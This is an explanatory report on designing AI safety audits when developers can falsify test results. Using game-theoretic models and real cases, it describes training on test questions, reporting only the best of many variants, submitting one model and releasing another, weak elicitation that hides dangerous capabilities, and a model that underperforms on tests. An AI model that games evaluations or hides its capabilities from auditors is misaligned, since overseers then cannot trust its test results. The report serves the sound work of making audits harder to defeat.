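# Audit design when AI developers can falsify what they submit

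## The audit problem and the ideas needed to analyse it

In an AI safety audit, someone other than the system's developer checks whether the system meets a stated safety standard. The auditor cannot observe safety directly, so it relies on test scores, data, reports and access to the model. Most of these come through the developer, who wants to pass. Audit design under falsification is the study of how to design the audit when the auditor expects the developer to doctor some of this material. Its tools come mostly from economics, because lenders, insurers and vehicle regulators have the same problem.

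### A developer, an auditor and a test score

Suppose a developer wants to release a finished model. The standard requires the model to refuse at least 90 of every 100 requests for help with serious harm, but it will refuse only 84 of every 100 such requests from real users. The developer knows this from its own testing, and the auditor does not.

The auditor's test consists of a few hundred harmful requests, and the developer has a fair idea of what they look like. Before submitting the model, the developer trains it a little more on requests of that kind. The model now refuses 93 in 100 harmful requests on the test, but still refuses only 84 in 100 elsewhere. The extra training also had drawbacks for the developer, because it used computing time, made the model refuse some harmless questions, and left several engineers knowing why the company did it.

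This is falsification, which means changing the data, model or report that enters the test without changing the true safety of the system. If the same training had raised the figure to 93 everywhere, it would have been safety work. The falsification cost is everything the developer gives up to falsify, excluding any penalty the auditor might impose.

The case is invented, but the worry behind it is real. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has said that launch decisions can depend on the quality of safety evaluations and that existing ones can be easy to manipulate, as Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Car regulation is an older precedent and the leading example in *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022). Some manufacturers fitted vehicles with "defeat devices", software that cut emissions during a test and let them rise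 again on the road. In the United States, manufacturers do most emissions testing at their own facilities, and the Environmental Protection Agency then audits the data and retests some of the vehicles. An AI developer that runs its own safety evaluations and submits the results is in much the same position as the carmaker.

### Who moves, and when

Perez-Richet and Skreta's model has three players: a designer who chooses the test, a receiver who approves or rejects, and an agent who wants approval. The designer acts in the receiver's interest, and in the emissions example the agency is both designer and receiver. In this report, the developer is the agent, and one auditor designs the test and makes the decision, except in arrangements that split the two jobs. AI auditing may well involve more bodies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes third-party auditors and an oversight institution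 that would accredit them and could fine them.

The baseline standard is the minimum level of true safety at which the auditor wants to approve a system, and *s* is a system's true safety minus that standard. The model above has *s* = −6. The auditor's payoff is *s* if it approves a system and 0 if it rejects it, so it wants to approve all compliant systems, those with *s* ≥ 0, and reject the rest. This is a crude description of AI risk, because the harm from an unsafe model need not be proportional to its shortfall on a refusal test. But *s* can be measured in units of harm instead without changing the rest of the analysis.

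The developer's payoff is 1 if the auditor approves the system and 0 if not, regardless of how safe the system is, minus the cost of falsification in the same unit. If release is worth $50 million and making a system that scores 84 appear to meet a pass mark of 90 costs $20 million, the falsification cost is 0.4. Perez-Richet and Skreta write the cost of passing off a true state *s* as a false state *t* as γ*c*(*t*|*s*), where *c* grows with the distance between the two states and γ scales the cost. A real developer would also lose if an unsafe system caused an accident after release, but the payoff has no separate term for that loss.

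The game has five steps:

1. The auditor fixes the test, and the developer can see it.
2. The developer chooses a falsification plan, which lays down what it will submit at each possible level of true safety.
3. The true safety of the system becomes settled.
4. The test runs on whatever the developer submits and gives a result.
5. The auditor works out what the result is worth and approves or rejects.

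The developer plans its falsification before it knows how safe its own system is. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that planning afterwards would make essentially no difference, because a plan that is best on average must also be best at practically every level of safety.

How much the auditor knows when it reaches the last step does matter. Under hidden falsification (called "covert" in the literature), the auditor expects some falsification but cannot see how much occurred. Under observable falsification ("overt"), the auditor learns how much the developer falsifies and then decides.

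### Private information and best responses

Private information is anything relevant to a decision that only one side knows. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Popular information* on the 2007 economics prize uses the sale of a piano to explain the trouble it causes. Erika is the seller and Peter the buyer, and neither knows what the piano is worth to the other. Suppose they each name a figure and trade halfway between the two if Peter's is higher. Erika then does well to name a little more than the piano is worth to her. She loses the sale only when Peter's figure is barely above what it is worth to her, and such a sale would have earned her almost nothing. In every other sale, she gets a better price.

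The developer with the 84 is in Erika's position, except that it loses something by overstating. Under hidden falsification, the auditor also can't see whether the developer has doctored the true figure, which is itself hidden. An audit therefore has to deal with two problems, which economists call adverse selection and moral hazard. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, describes adverse selection as the problem of getting people to share honestly what they know, and moral hazard as the problem of getting them to act as they should when nobody can watch.

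A player's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others are doing. Suppose the auditor approves every system that scores 90 or more. The developer whose system scored 84 gets 0 if it submits honestly and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 if it falsifies, so its best response is to falsify. If falsifying reduced its payoff by 1.2 instead of 0.4, it would get −0.2 from falsifying, and its best response would be to submit honestly.

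### What a pass is worth

Suppose that, of 100 submissions, 40 come from systems that truly refuse 96 requests in 100, and 60 come from systems that refuse 84. A submission passes the test at 90 or above and fails otherwise.

If nobody falsifies, 40 systems pass and all of them are compliant. If half of the noncompliant developers falsify, 70 systems pass and 40 of those are compliant, so a pass means a 57% chance of compliance. If all sixty falsify, everybody passes, and a pass means a 40% chance, which is what the auditor believed before it opened the file. The arithmetic is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

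P(compliant | pass) = P(pass | compliant) × P(compliant) / P(pass)

If half of the noncompliant developers falsify, the probability that a passing developer is compliant is 1 × 0.4 / 0.7, or 0.57. The auditor has a sound estimate of how many developers falsify but hasn't caught any of them, so it discounts every pass, including those of honest developers.

### Equilibrium

The auditor and developer now respond to each other, and the falsification cost is 0.4. The auditor gains 6 from approving a compliant system and loses 6 from approving a noncompliant one, so it wants to approve a system with a passing result only if that system is at least 50% likely to be compliant.

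If the auditor approves every pass, all sixty noncompliant developers falsify. Only 40% of passes are then compliant, so the auditor should reject them all. But if it rejects them all, no developer falsifies, every pass is honest, and the auditor should approve. In the only equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, forty of the sixty noncompliant developers falsify and the auditor approves 40% of the passes.

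Eighty systems now pass and half of them are compliant, so the auditor gains nothing on average by approving a pass and has no reason to prefer approving to rejecting. A noncompliant developer who falsifies gives up 0.4 for a 40% chance of getting 1, so on average it gains nothing, the same as if it were honest. Each side is therefore playing a best response to the other, meaning that neither can do better by changing course alone. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, or just an equilibrium.

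Perez-Richet and Skreta use a version that also covers beliefs, the perfect Bayesian equilibrium. The auditor must revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies and make the best decision it can given those beliefs, and the developer must falsify in the way that benefits it most given how the auditor decides. This is demanding because the auditor has to be right about how often developers falsify. An agency with decades of experience testing vehicles might manage that, but an auditor looking at a new kind of AI evaluation has much less to go on.

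In the example, the auditor approves 16 compliant systems and 16 noncompliant ones out of 100 submissions. The gains and losses cancel, so the auditor would have done as well by rejecting all the submissions without reading any of them.

### Changing the rules

So far we have treated the test as fixed. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose the rules themselves to get the best result once everyone responds to them, given what people know and want. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) traces the field to the economist Leonid Hurwicz. He described a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed beforehand turns those messages into an outcome. An audit fits that description, with the submission as the message and approval or rejection as the outcome.

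Myerson gives an example of how much the rules matter. A seller values an object at either $0 or $80, and a buyer values it at either $100 or $20. All four combinations are equally likely, and each side knows only its own value. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, has them trade at the midpoint. This seemingly fair rule rewards lying, because a seller whose true value is $0 expects 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $50 = $30 from honesty but 0.5 × $90 = $45 from claiming $80.

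Myerson then changes the rule. When the seller says $0 and the buyer says $100, they always trade, at $50. When only one of them reports being this eager, they trade with probability 5/6, at the price that just satisfies the reluctant side ($20 or $80). The $0 seller now expects $33.33 whether honest or lying, and so no longer has a reason to lie. Economists call such a rule incentive compatible. Its drawback is that the mediator prevents a worthwhile trade one time in twelve.

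A designer could try endlessly many sets of rules, but the revelation principle narrows the search. It states that any outcome people reach in equilibrium under one set of rules can also be reached under a set of rules where everyone tells the truth. The designer can therefore consider only rules of the second kind without missing any achievable outcome.

The midpoint rule illustrates why. In one equilibrium, the seller always claims $80 and the buyer is honest. The object then sells for $90 if the buyer values it at $100, and otherwise does not sell. Suppose a new mediator announces that she will treat every seller as an $80 seller, whatever the seller tells her. The same trades happen at the same price, and the seller gains nothing by lying because the mediator already acts as if the seller had told the most profitable lie. Myerson's proof generalises this example. Anyone who wanted to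 lie to such a mediator would also have wanted to depart from their equilibrium strategy in the original game, and in equilibrium nobody does. The argument assumes that lying is no more costly than telling the truth, and this assumption fails when there is a falsification cost.

### Where the ideas come from

Robert Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied contracts between two parties when only one sees how a venture turned out. The other can learn the result only through costly verification, such as an audit, and the contract specifies in advance when to verify. In his model, misreporting is free and verification never errs. Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, instead assumed that the result is public but one party can falsify it at a cost. Perez-Richet and Skreta extended the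 study of costly falsification from contracts to the design of tests. Research continues on both verification and falsification. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) studies decisions based on evidence that people can falsify at a cost, such as transcripts or disability certificates. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies a principal who chooses how likely it is to audit each possible report.

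### Three questions

In the example above, the auditor gained nothing by using a plain pass mark at the baseline standard. It could instead move the mark, report a finer result than pass or fail, or make the decision partly at random. How well each option works depends on what falsification costs the developer.

An auditor that can observe the falsification can respond to it. Suppose the auditor writes some fresh requests of its own and finds that the model refuses 84 in 100 of them, compared with the 93 in 100 on the official test. It could reject every developer with such a gap, or it could keep the official result but give it less weight. It might also want a different test from the start, designed around its ability to observe the gap.

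Committing to an audit strategy in advance and publishing it are separate decisions. Commitment matters because the auditor may be tempted to abandon a good rule. If the threat of expensive checks has kept every developer honest, each check looks like a waste of money when it comes due, but a developer who foresees that the auditor will skip it has no reason to stay honest. Disclosure determines what the developer knows about the strategy. An auditor could commit to checking one submission in five and announce that rate, without revealing how it picks submissions or what it looks for.

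## What developers can falsify and what it costs them

The same training can both falsify a test and improve the system. In the earlier example, training raised the refusal rate on the test from 84% to 93% without making the model safer. If the refusal rate among real users had also risen, to 87%, three of the nine points would be real improvement and the other six would be falsification.

### Where falsification begins

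A mistake can distort a test as badly as deliberate falsification. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) describes a mistake that a German research consortium admitted in July 2026 to making when it trained its open language model, Soofi S. The consortium had trained the model on practice questions made by rephrasing the training portions of 25 standard benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). One benchmark, the science test GPQA, has no training portion, but the site that hosts it labels all of its questions "train". The consortium's software relied on that label, so it used the actual test questions as source material.

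During training, the model's score on the affected questions rose from 32.3 to 43.4. The rise looked like its progress on other tests, so nobody on the team noticed the error. Outsiders found it because the consortium had published its data. The consortium then dropped GPQA and recalculated the results for all 16 models in its comparison, and the ranking stayed the same.

Whether the team did this on purpose matters to someone designing a test, though not to someone reading the GPQA score. Higher costs or stricter rules can deter a developer from cheating but not from misreading a label by accident.

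Selective disclosure means leaving out true information. A developer that runs six safety tests and reports only five has falsified its report if the rules require it to report all six, or if it claims to have run only five. This is so even if the five reported results are unaltered.

A model may also do worse on a test than it could, without anyone at the developer intending it. The developer has not falsified anything in that case, because it submitted the system as it is. It has falsified its submission if it trained the model to underperform, or if it noticed the behaviour and left it out of the report.

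### Training on the test

A developer that trains its model on test questions raises the model's score on those questions but leaves its true ability roughly unchanged. Training on material that only resembles the test is a borderline case, to be judged by how much of the gain carries over to other tasks. The Soofi team intended its practice questions to teach the model the format of the tests, and it disclosed them. A student who works through old exam papers similarly learns the format, along with some of the subject.

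In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of training on data from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They trained models on a fixed budget and varied the share of Arena data. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Other tasks benefited little. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model, so the gain may not appear among human voters. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena scores, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on Arena data.

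Even a gain confined to the Arena would not prove falsification, because Arena questions come from real users and a developer might train on them to please its own users. An auditor would need to know how far the gain extends beyond the Arena and why the developer chose the training data.

Training on test material adds little expense because it replaces other data within the same budget. Obtaining the questions may be harder. Public questions are free, and Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *Between Rigor and Reality* that they can enter training data unintentionally. Private questions should be safer, but the evaluator still has to send them to the model, which may run on the developer's own server, where the developer could record them.

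TecnoAndroid's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash sotto accusa* (2026) reports an allegation made on that basis in October 2026 against the Chinese developer MiniMax. The benchmark AA-Omniscience has about 6,000 questions, and only 600 are public. When the firm Artificial Analysis tested MiniMax's M3 in June, outsiders could reach the model only through MiniMax's own servers. A commentator known as Binkg suggested that MiniMax had picked the test questions out of its traffic and trained its next model, M3.1 Flash, on them.

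Binkg's evidence was a published question, reworded slightly so that the correct answer changed. By Binkg's account, every other model tried got it right, but M3.1 Flash gave the answer to the original. This is weak evidence that MiniMax captured private questions, because the question came from the public 600 and the result suggests at most that the model had memorised a public question.

### Reporting the best of many attempts

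Chatbot Arena also let developers enter several variants of a model under anonymous names before release, publish one, and never reveal how the others had scored. Singh and colleagues, most of whom work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, assembled records of 2 million head-to-head votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To identify the anonymous models, they sampled matches on the site from January to March 2025. They found 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the separate vision leaderboard.

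An Arena score is partly luck, because each model meets a limited number of voters. A developer that keeps the highest of several scores will tend to pick a lucky one. If β̂₁ to β̂ₙ are the measured scores of *N* equally good variants, then

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂ₙ)] > E[β̂ₖ]

which means that the best of the *N* scores is on average higher than a single score would be.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the live site. They entered the same Cohere model twice without telling LMArena, and the two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The margins of error overlap in both pairs, so the experiment shows that a second entry can move a developer up the table but gives only a rough idea of how far. The size of the gain is also unclear from their simulation, because the paper's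 summary of findings gives about 100 points from 10 variants and its main text gives about 50 points from 20.

LMArena replied that the original simulation drew scores from a bell curve of arbitrary width, and that the width determined the answer. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would shrink to nothing as new users voted on the released model. It also said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. Still, it promised that whenever a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would mark scores as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes.

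LMArena is right that new votes remove the luck, as long as people keep voting. A safety audit that tests a model once and then approves it has no later results to correct for luck. New votes also don't help when the variants really differ. LMArena counts picking the best variant as real improvement, and for Arena voters it is, but the variant they like most may be no better at anything else. The software developer Simon Willison also criticized LMArena's first reply, which stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. He thought this missed the point, because companies that can quietly withdraw their worse results have a strong incentive to game the ranking.

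Singh and colleagues could not show how much Meta gained from selective disclosure because they had no access to the scores of its 27 variants. LMArena's rules also allowed Meta to disclose scores selectively. In an audit that requires every result, leaving out scores would falsify the report.

The variants themselves may cost almost nothing extra, because developers usually finish a project with several candidates anyway. Putting more variants on the site can also help a developer collect more prompts. When Cohere had three variants there instead of one, the proportion of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

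Passing by luck quickly becomes unlikely, though, as a model's true refusal rate falls further below the pass mark. Suppose a safety test draws 400 new harmful requests each time, a model must refuse at least 90% of them to pass, and a developer keeps submitting variants that are all equally safe. About one attempt in eight will pass if the variants truly refuse 88% of such requests, but fewer than one in 2,000 will if they refuse 84%.

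### Submitting one model and releasing another

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for one of the models, Maverick. The announcement, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

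LMArena then added the public version to the leaderboard and released more than 2,000 of the matches. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental model's answers in these matches tended to be longer, with more formatting and many emoticons. Meta said it experiments with all kinds of variants. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. But Meta had not told leaderboard readers that the score did not apply to the model they could download.

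The substitution is therefore well established, and the dispute was about whether Meta had been open enough about it. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, went further in a January 2026 interview with the *Financial Times*, saying that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reports that he explained that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". LeCun was a senior insider, but he was leaving and openly critical of how Meta ran its AI work. Neither the substitution nor his remarks support a separate allegation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test sets, which Meta denied.

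To substitute a model, a developer has to build and run a second version, and the staff who prepare it will know that it isn't the one on sale. The expense is small if only the chat style changes. Meta suffered more from being exposed, if Yann LeCun's account is right. VnExpress' *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’* quotes him as saying that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, lost confidence in everyone involved and "basically sidelined the entire Gen AI organization".

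Substituting a better model can raise a score by up to the difference in performance between the two models. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) analyses a company that shows the auditor a compliant model and then deploys a different one that agrees with it only on the cases the auditor inspected. Inspecting more cases and tightening the standard reduce the company's room to do this but never eliminate it.

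### Hiding capabilities and incidents

In tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, the developer wants a low score rather than a high one. The score depends heavily on elicitation, the work testers do to get the best performance out of a model, for example by improving the instructions, adding tools or allowing more attempts. If the developer puts little effort into this, the model appears less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

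Falsifying a result through weak elicitation saves the developer money, because the honest test costs more. Perez-Richet and Skreta assume that the cost of falsification is never below zero, so their model doesn't quite cover this case. The developer does give up knowledge of its own product, unless it also runs the proper test in private, in which case it pays for that test and some of its staff know both results. An auditor will also find it hard to tell weak elicitation from honest error, since a careful tester with too little time could get the same low score.

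Auditors can use logs and incident reports to learn how a system has behaved in use. A developer can make the system look safer by deleting incidents or playing them down. Editing a file is easy, but the engineers who dealt with the incident will remember it, customers may have their own records, and the developer has to make its other documents match. These difficulties grow with the number of incidents the developer hides.

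*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) derives a similar relationship for a company that alters its model's answers during a fairness audit. The number of answers the company must change is proportional to the amount of unfairness it wants to hide and to the size of the smallest protected group in the audit. Suppose the model's approval rate is 15 percentage points lower for one group than for another, and the company wants the gap to look like 5 points. It must change about 10 answers if the smaller group has 100 members, and about 100 if that group has 1,000. Each changed answer adds to the risk of discovery.

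Developers may prefer methods they can describe innocently. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that outright fabrication risks severe penalties, whereas a developer can document editing a model as "post-processing" and looking for the most convenient model as "model search".

### The Volkswagen case

The standard example from outside AI is Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars with a defeat device in the United States from the 2009 to the 2015 model years. The device was engine software that detected an official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and engine running time, and ran the emission controls in full only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

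Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by testing cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had hired them to measure emissions from diesel cars in America during normal driving, and they fitted portable equipment to three cars. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met it in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. The researchers published their results in 2014, regulators pressed Volkswagen for an explanation, and in September 2015 it admitted to the device.

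In 2017, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties. The affair has cost it more than €30 billion in total, including buybacks and repairs. Almost none of this is falsification cost, because the company paid it only after getting caught. The software was cheap by comparison, and because it acted only during tests, the company avoided the drawbacks of full emission controls on the road. The software also worked about as well for the car 35 times over the limit as for the one 5 times over.

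### How the cost grows with the lie

Perez-Richet and Skreta write the cost of making true state *s* look like *t* as γ*c*(*t*|*s*). In their model, this cost can include technical expense, the discomfort of lying, the loss from behaving differently than one otherwise would, expected fines and damage to reputation. When designing an audit, it is better to keep fines separate, because the authorities can raise them directly and have much less influence over the other costs.

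Besides assuming that bigger lies cost more, they assume that one large upward lie costs no more than a chain of smaller ones that adds up to it:

*c*(*t*|*s*) ≤ *c*(*r*|*s*) + *c*(*t*|*r*), for *s* < *r* < *t*

The table shows what this allows when the cost grows in different ways. In every row, making an 84 look like a 90 still costs 0.4, and approval is worth 1.

| How the cost grows | From 88 to 90 | From 84 to 90 | From 60 to 90 |
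|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly fixed (0.3, plus 1/60 per point) | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| In proportion to the lie | 0.13 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| With the square of the lie | 0.04 | 0.40 | 10.00 |

If a score of 90 guarantees approval, a developer will falsify whenever the cost of doing so is below 1. When the cost is mostly fixed, even the developer at 60 falsifies, and the auditor approves some very unsafe systems. When the cost is proportional to the size of the lie, only developers above 75 falsify. Squared costs deter everyone below about 80, but they break the second assumption, because a single six-point lie costs 0.4 while two three-point lies cost 0.2 together. Perez-Richet and Skreta's results don't automatically apply to costs of this kind.

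How fast the cost of falsification rises with the size of the exaggeration depends on the method an AI developer uses. For repeated attempts that rely on luck, the cost rises with the square of the exaggeration, or even faster. For altered records, it is closer to proportional. Substituting a model has a mostly fixed cost, as cheating did for Volkswagen, because once a developer has built a special version for the test, making it look much safer costs little more. Training on the test is probably similar once the developer has the questions.

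Chou and colleagues offer some evidence that developers can tell a large lie with little effect on a model's measured error. Using four datasets for predicting outcomes such as loan repayment and rearrest, they edited models to reverse the decision about one person while leaving every other prediction they scored unchanged. This worked for all but one of the people they tried, and a standard measure of the model's error stayed within 1% of the original.

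The researchers then tried a bigger lie, pushing the predicted probability to 0.9 or 0.1. This worked for 99.9% of people in the two largest datasets but only 30% in the smallest, which covers 1,000 German loan applicants. A single false prediction weighs more in a small test, so the larger lie often pushed the error past the 1% limit. The same approach works on totals. By editing a model or searching among plausible ones, they completely reversed an estimate of how climate change affects wildfires in California. These models are much simpler than a chatbot, but the results suggest that requiring accuracy alone won't make large lies difficult.

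The cost of falsification also differs between developers. A developer that runs its own servers can see an evaluator's questions, and one with dozens of finished variants can pick among them. The model measures cost as a share of the release's value, so the $20 million falsification in the earlier example would cost 0.004 instead of 0.4 if the release were worth $5 billion. The developers with the most to gain from approval may therefore have the lowest costs by this measure.

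Perez-Richet and Skreta treat γ as public knowledge. They contrast this with work by Frankel and Kartik and by Ball, in which each party's ability to game the test is known only to that party, so a score reflects both quality and skill at gaming. Suppose the cost of falsifying a score is proportional to the points added, and adding six points costs one developer 0.4 and another 1.2. If the first developer scores 90, its true score could be as low as 75, but if the second scores 90, its true score could be no lower than 85. An auditor that doesn't know which developer it is dealing with has to interpret a 90 the same way from either.

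None of the AI cases includes a record of what the developer spent, so any figure for γ is a guess. This is a practical obstacle to using formal audit designs. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) proposes a design that requires a calibrated model of the developer's costs, and so far its evaluation has used only simulated harms. The paper suggests testing whether simpler rules would work nearly as well without knowledge of those costs.

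## The best test when falsification is hidden

Perez-Richet and Skreta work out the best test for an auditor who knows what falsification costs the developer but can't see whether it has taken place. The test's main feature is a pass mark above the level of safety the auditor cares about. Many compliant developers reach that mark by exaggerating. When falsification is cheap, the auditor must also approve a few noncompliant systems at random, and when it is cheaper still, the auditor must also reject some compliant ones.

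### What the auditor can choose

As before, *s* is a system's true safety minus the baseline standard, and approval is worth *s* to the auditor and 1 to the developer. A test attaches a chance of approval, τ(*t*), to every measured score *t*, and the developer knows all of these chances in advance. If its system is truly at *s*, submitting it as a *t* is worth

τ(*t*) − γ*c*(*t*|*s*)

to the developer, which picks the score that makes this largest. An honest submission costs nothing and is worth τ(*s*).

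When falsification is hidden, the auditor loses nothing by considering only tests that return "approve" or "reject", leaving out those that give grades or detailed findings. Whatever the grade, the auditor must either approve or reject, and its response to a grade can't depend on falsification it doesn't see. The developer therefore cares only about the chance of approval that each score brings. The auditor could replace the grades with "approve" and "reject", issued with the same chances, without changing anyone's behavior. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this the recommendation principle. The auditor must also be willing to follow the recommendations, but the best test always meets this condition, and the auditor would gain nothing by committing in advance to the decision as well as the test.

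If falsification is free (γ = 0), no test works. Every developer submits whatever scores best, so all of them have the same chance of approval and the result carries no information about *s*. The auditor keeps its original opinion and approves every system if the average one is worth approving, and none if it isn't. Harder questions don't help, because developers can also fake those answers for free. When falsification is hidden, the auditor can learn about *s* only because falsifying has a cost that rises with the size of the lie.

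### Raising the pass mark

In Perez-Richet and Skreta's numerical example, true safety is equally likely to be anywhere between −3 and 2, and exaggerating it by a distance *d* lowers the developer's payoff by γ*d*/(1 + *d*). For the refusal test, this could represent true refusal rates between 87% and 92% and a baseline standard of 90%. The first percentage point of exaggeration lowers the payoff by γ/2 and the second by only another γ/6, and the total reduction is always less than γ.

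The average system is at −0.5, so an auditor without a test would reject everything and get 0. An auditor that could see true safety would approve the compliant 40%, which are worth 1 each on average, and get 0.4 per submission.

When γ = 2, a developer loses exactly as much by exaggerating one point as it gains from approval. With the pass mark at 0, every developer whose system is truly between −1 and 0 exaggerates and passes. The auditor approves 60% of submissions and gets a payoff of 0.3. A third of the approved submissions are noncompliant.

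If the auditor moves the pass mark to 1, a developer below 0 would have to lie by more than a point to pass, and approval isn't worth that much falsification. Developers between 0 and 1 still find it worthwhile to exaggerate. The auditor now approves all the compliant systems and no others, so it gets the full 0.4, although it still can't see true safety and half of the submissions it approves are false. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification. The pass mark is the operational standard, and the baseline standard is still 0.

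Raising the mark does not change the amount of falsification. Under either mark, developers within a point below it exaggerate up to it, at an average cost of about 0.12 per submission across all developers. The higher mark shifts the falsification from noncompliant developers to compliant ones.

The auditor can't get the same outcome with honest reports by approving any score of 0 or more, though the revelation principle might suggest it could. That test earned the auditor 0.3. When the mark is at 1, a developer at −1 must lie by two points to pass, and the cost of 1.33 is too high to be worthwhile. When the mark is at 0, it has to lie by only one point, which is worthwhile. The principle fails here because lowering the mark so that compliant developers needn't exaggerate also makes it easier for noncompliant developers to pass.

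### Paying developers not to cheat

At γ = 1.3, a developer can gain from lying by up to 3.33 points. To keep out everyone below 0, the auditor would have to set the pass mark at 3.33, but no system is safer than 2. The auditor can set the mark at 2, though developers down to −1.33 will still reach it. The auditor's payoff is then 0.22, and 40% of its approvals are noncompliant. This payoff is higher than with a mark at 0, which every developer would reach, but well below 0.4.

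The auditor can do better by giving honest low scores a small chance of approval. A developer whose true score is just below 0 can falsify it to 2 at a cost of 1.3 × 2/3 = 0.87. Approval is worth 1, so the developer gains 0.13. If the auditor approves scores just below 0 with a probability of 13%, the developer does as well by being honest. A developer at −1 would have to spend 0.975, so a 2.5% chance is enough. Below −1.33, falsifying costs more than approval is worth, so the auditor doesn't need to offer any chance of approval.

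If *ŝ* is the operational standard and *p* the chance of approval for scores that reach it, the whole test is

τ(*s*) = *p* if *s* ≥ *ŝ*, and otherwise *p* − γ*c*(*ŝ*|*s*), or 0 where that is negative.

Here *ŝ* = 2 and *p* = 1. The compliant developers exaggerate to 2 and the auditor approves them all. The noncompliant ones submit honestly, and the auditor approves a few of those above −1.33. Its payoff rises from 0.22 to 0.39, and the noncompliant share of approvals falls from 40% to under 4%. (In the published paper, one formula for this case has the chance for noncompliant systems as γ(1 − *c*), which would be 43% just below the standard. The formula for the test itself, 1 − γ*c*, gives the 13%, and it is the one that cancels the gain from lying.)

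Every developer between −1.33 and 2 is now indifferent between lying and honesty, but the auditor needs compliant developers to lie and noncompliant ones to be honest. Perez-Richet and Skreta assume that indifferent developers do what the auditor wants. The auditor can make lying strictly better for compliant developers by reducing the chance of approval for scores from 0 up to 2, even to zero. It could make honesty strictly better for noncompliant developers by slightly raising their chance of approval. If the auditor does reduce the chance to zero, the test looks perverse, because a measured score of 1 is always rejected while a measured score of −0.5 has about a 7% chance of approval.

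### Turning away compliant systems

At γ = 1, even the worst developer can tell the largest lie without losing more than it would gain from approval. If scores of 2 guaranteed approval, the auditor would have to give honest developers at −3 a 17% chance of approval and those just below 0 a 33% chance. The auditor's payoff would be 0.22.

The auditor can reduce these chances by lowering *p*, because a developer that might be rejected even with a top score gains less from faking one. This also hurts compliant developers. Lowering *p* by one percentage point takes a point off the chance of approval for every developer that has any chance, so it benefits the auditor as long as those developers' systems are noncompliant on average.

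At first the group is everyone from −3 to 2, whose average is −0.5, so the auditor reduces *p*. As *p* falls, the least safe developers lose their chance and the average of the rest rises, reaching 0 once only the systems from −2 to 2 have a chance. Perez-Richet and Skreta call the lower end of this range *s*₀. The auditor stops at *p* = 0.8, which is the cost of lying from −2 up to 2, because further cuts would do more harm than good.

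It then approves compliant systems 80% of the time. A noncompliant system has at most a 13% chance of approval, and one below −2 has no chance. The auditor gets 0.31, compared with nothing from a plain pass mark at 0. If the average submission had been compliant to begin with, lowering *p* would never have helped.

### Why no other test does better

Theorem 1 in the paper says how to choose the two numbers at any cost, when the average system is noncompliant. The operational standard *ŝ* is the highest score that a developer exactly at the baseline can afford to fake, meaning γ*c*(*ŝ*|0) ≤ 1, or the top of the scale if it can afford everything. The top chance of approval is

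*p* = min{1, γ*c*(*s*ₘₐₓ|*s*₀)}

where *s*ₘₐₓ is the safest possible system, at 2 in the example. This creates three regions. At γ of 1.5 or more, the auditor gets the same result as if it could see true safety. From 1.25 to 1.5, it approves all the compliant systems and a few others. Below 1.25, it also rejects some compliant ones.

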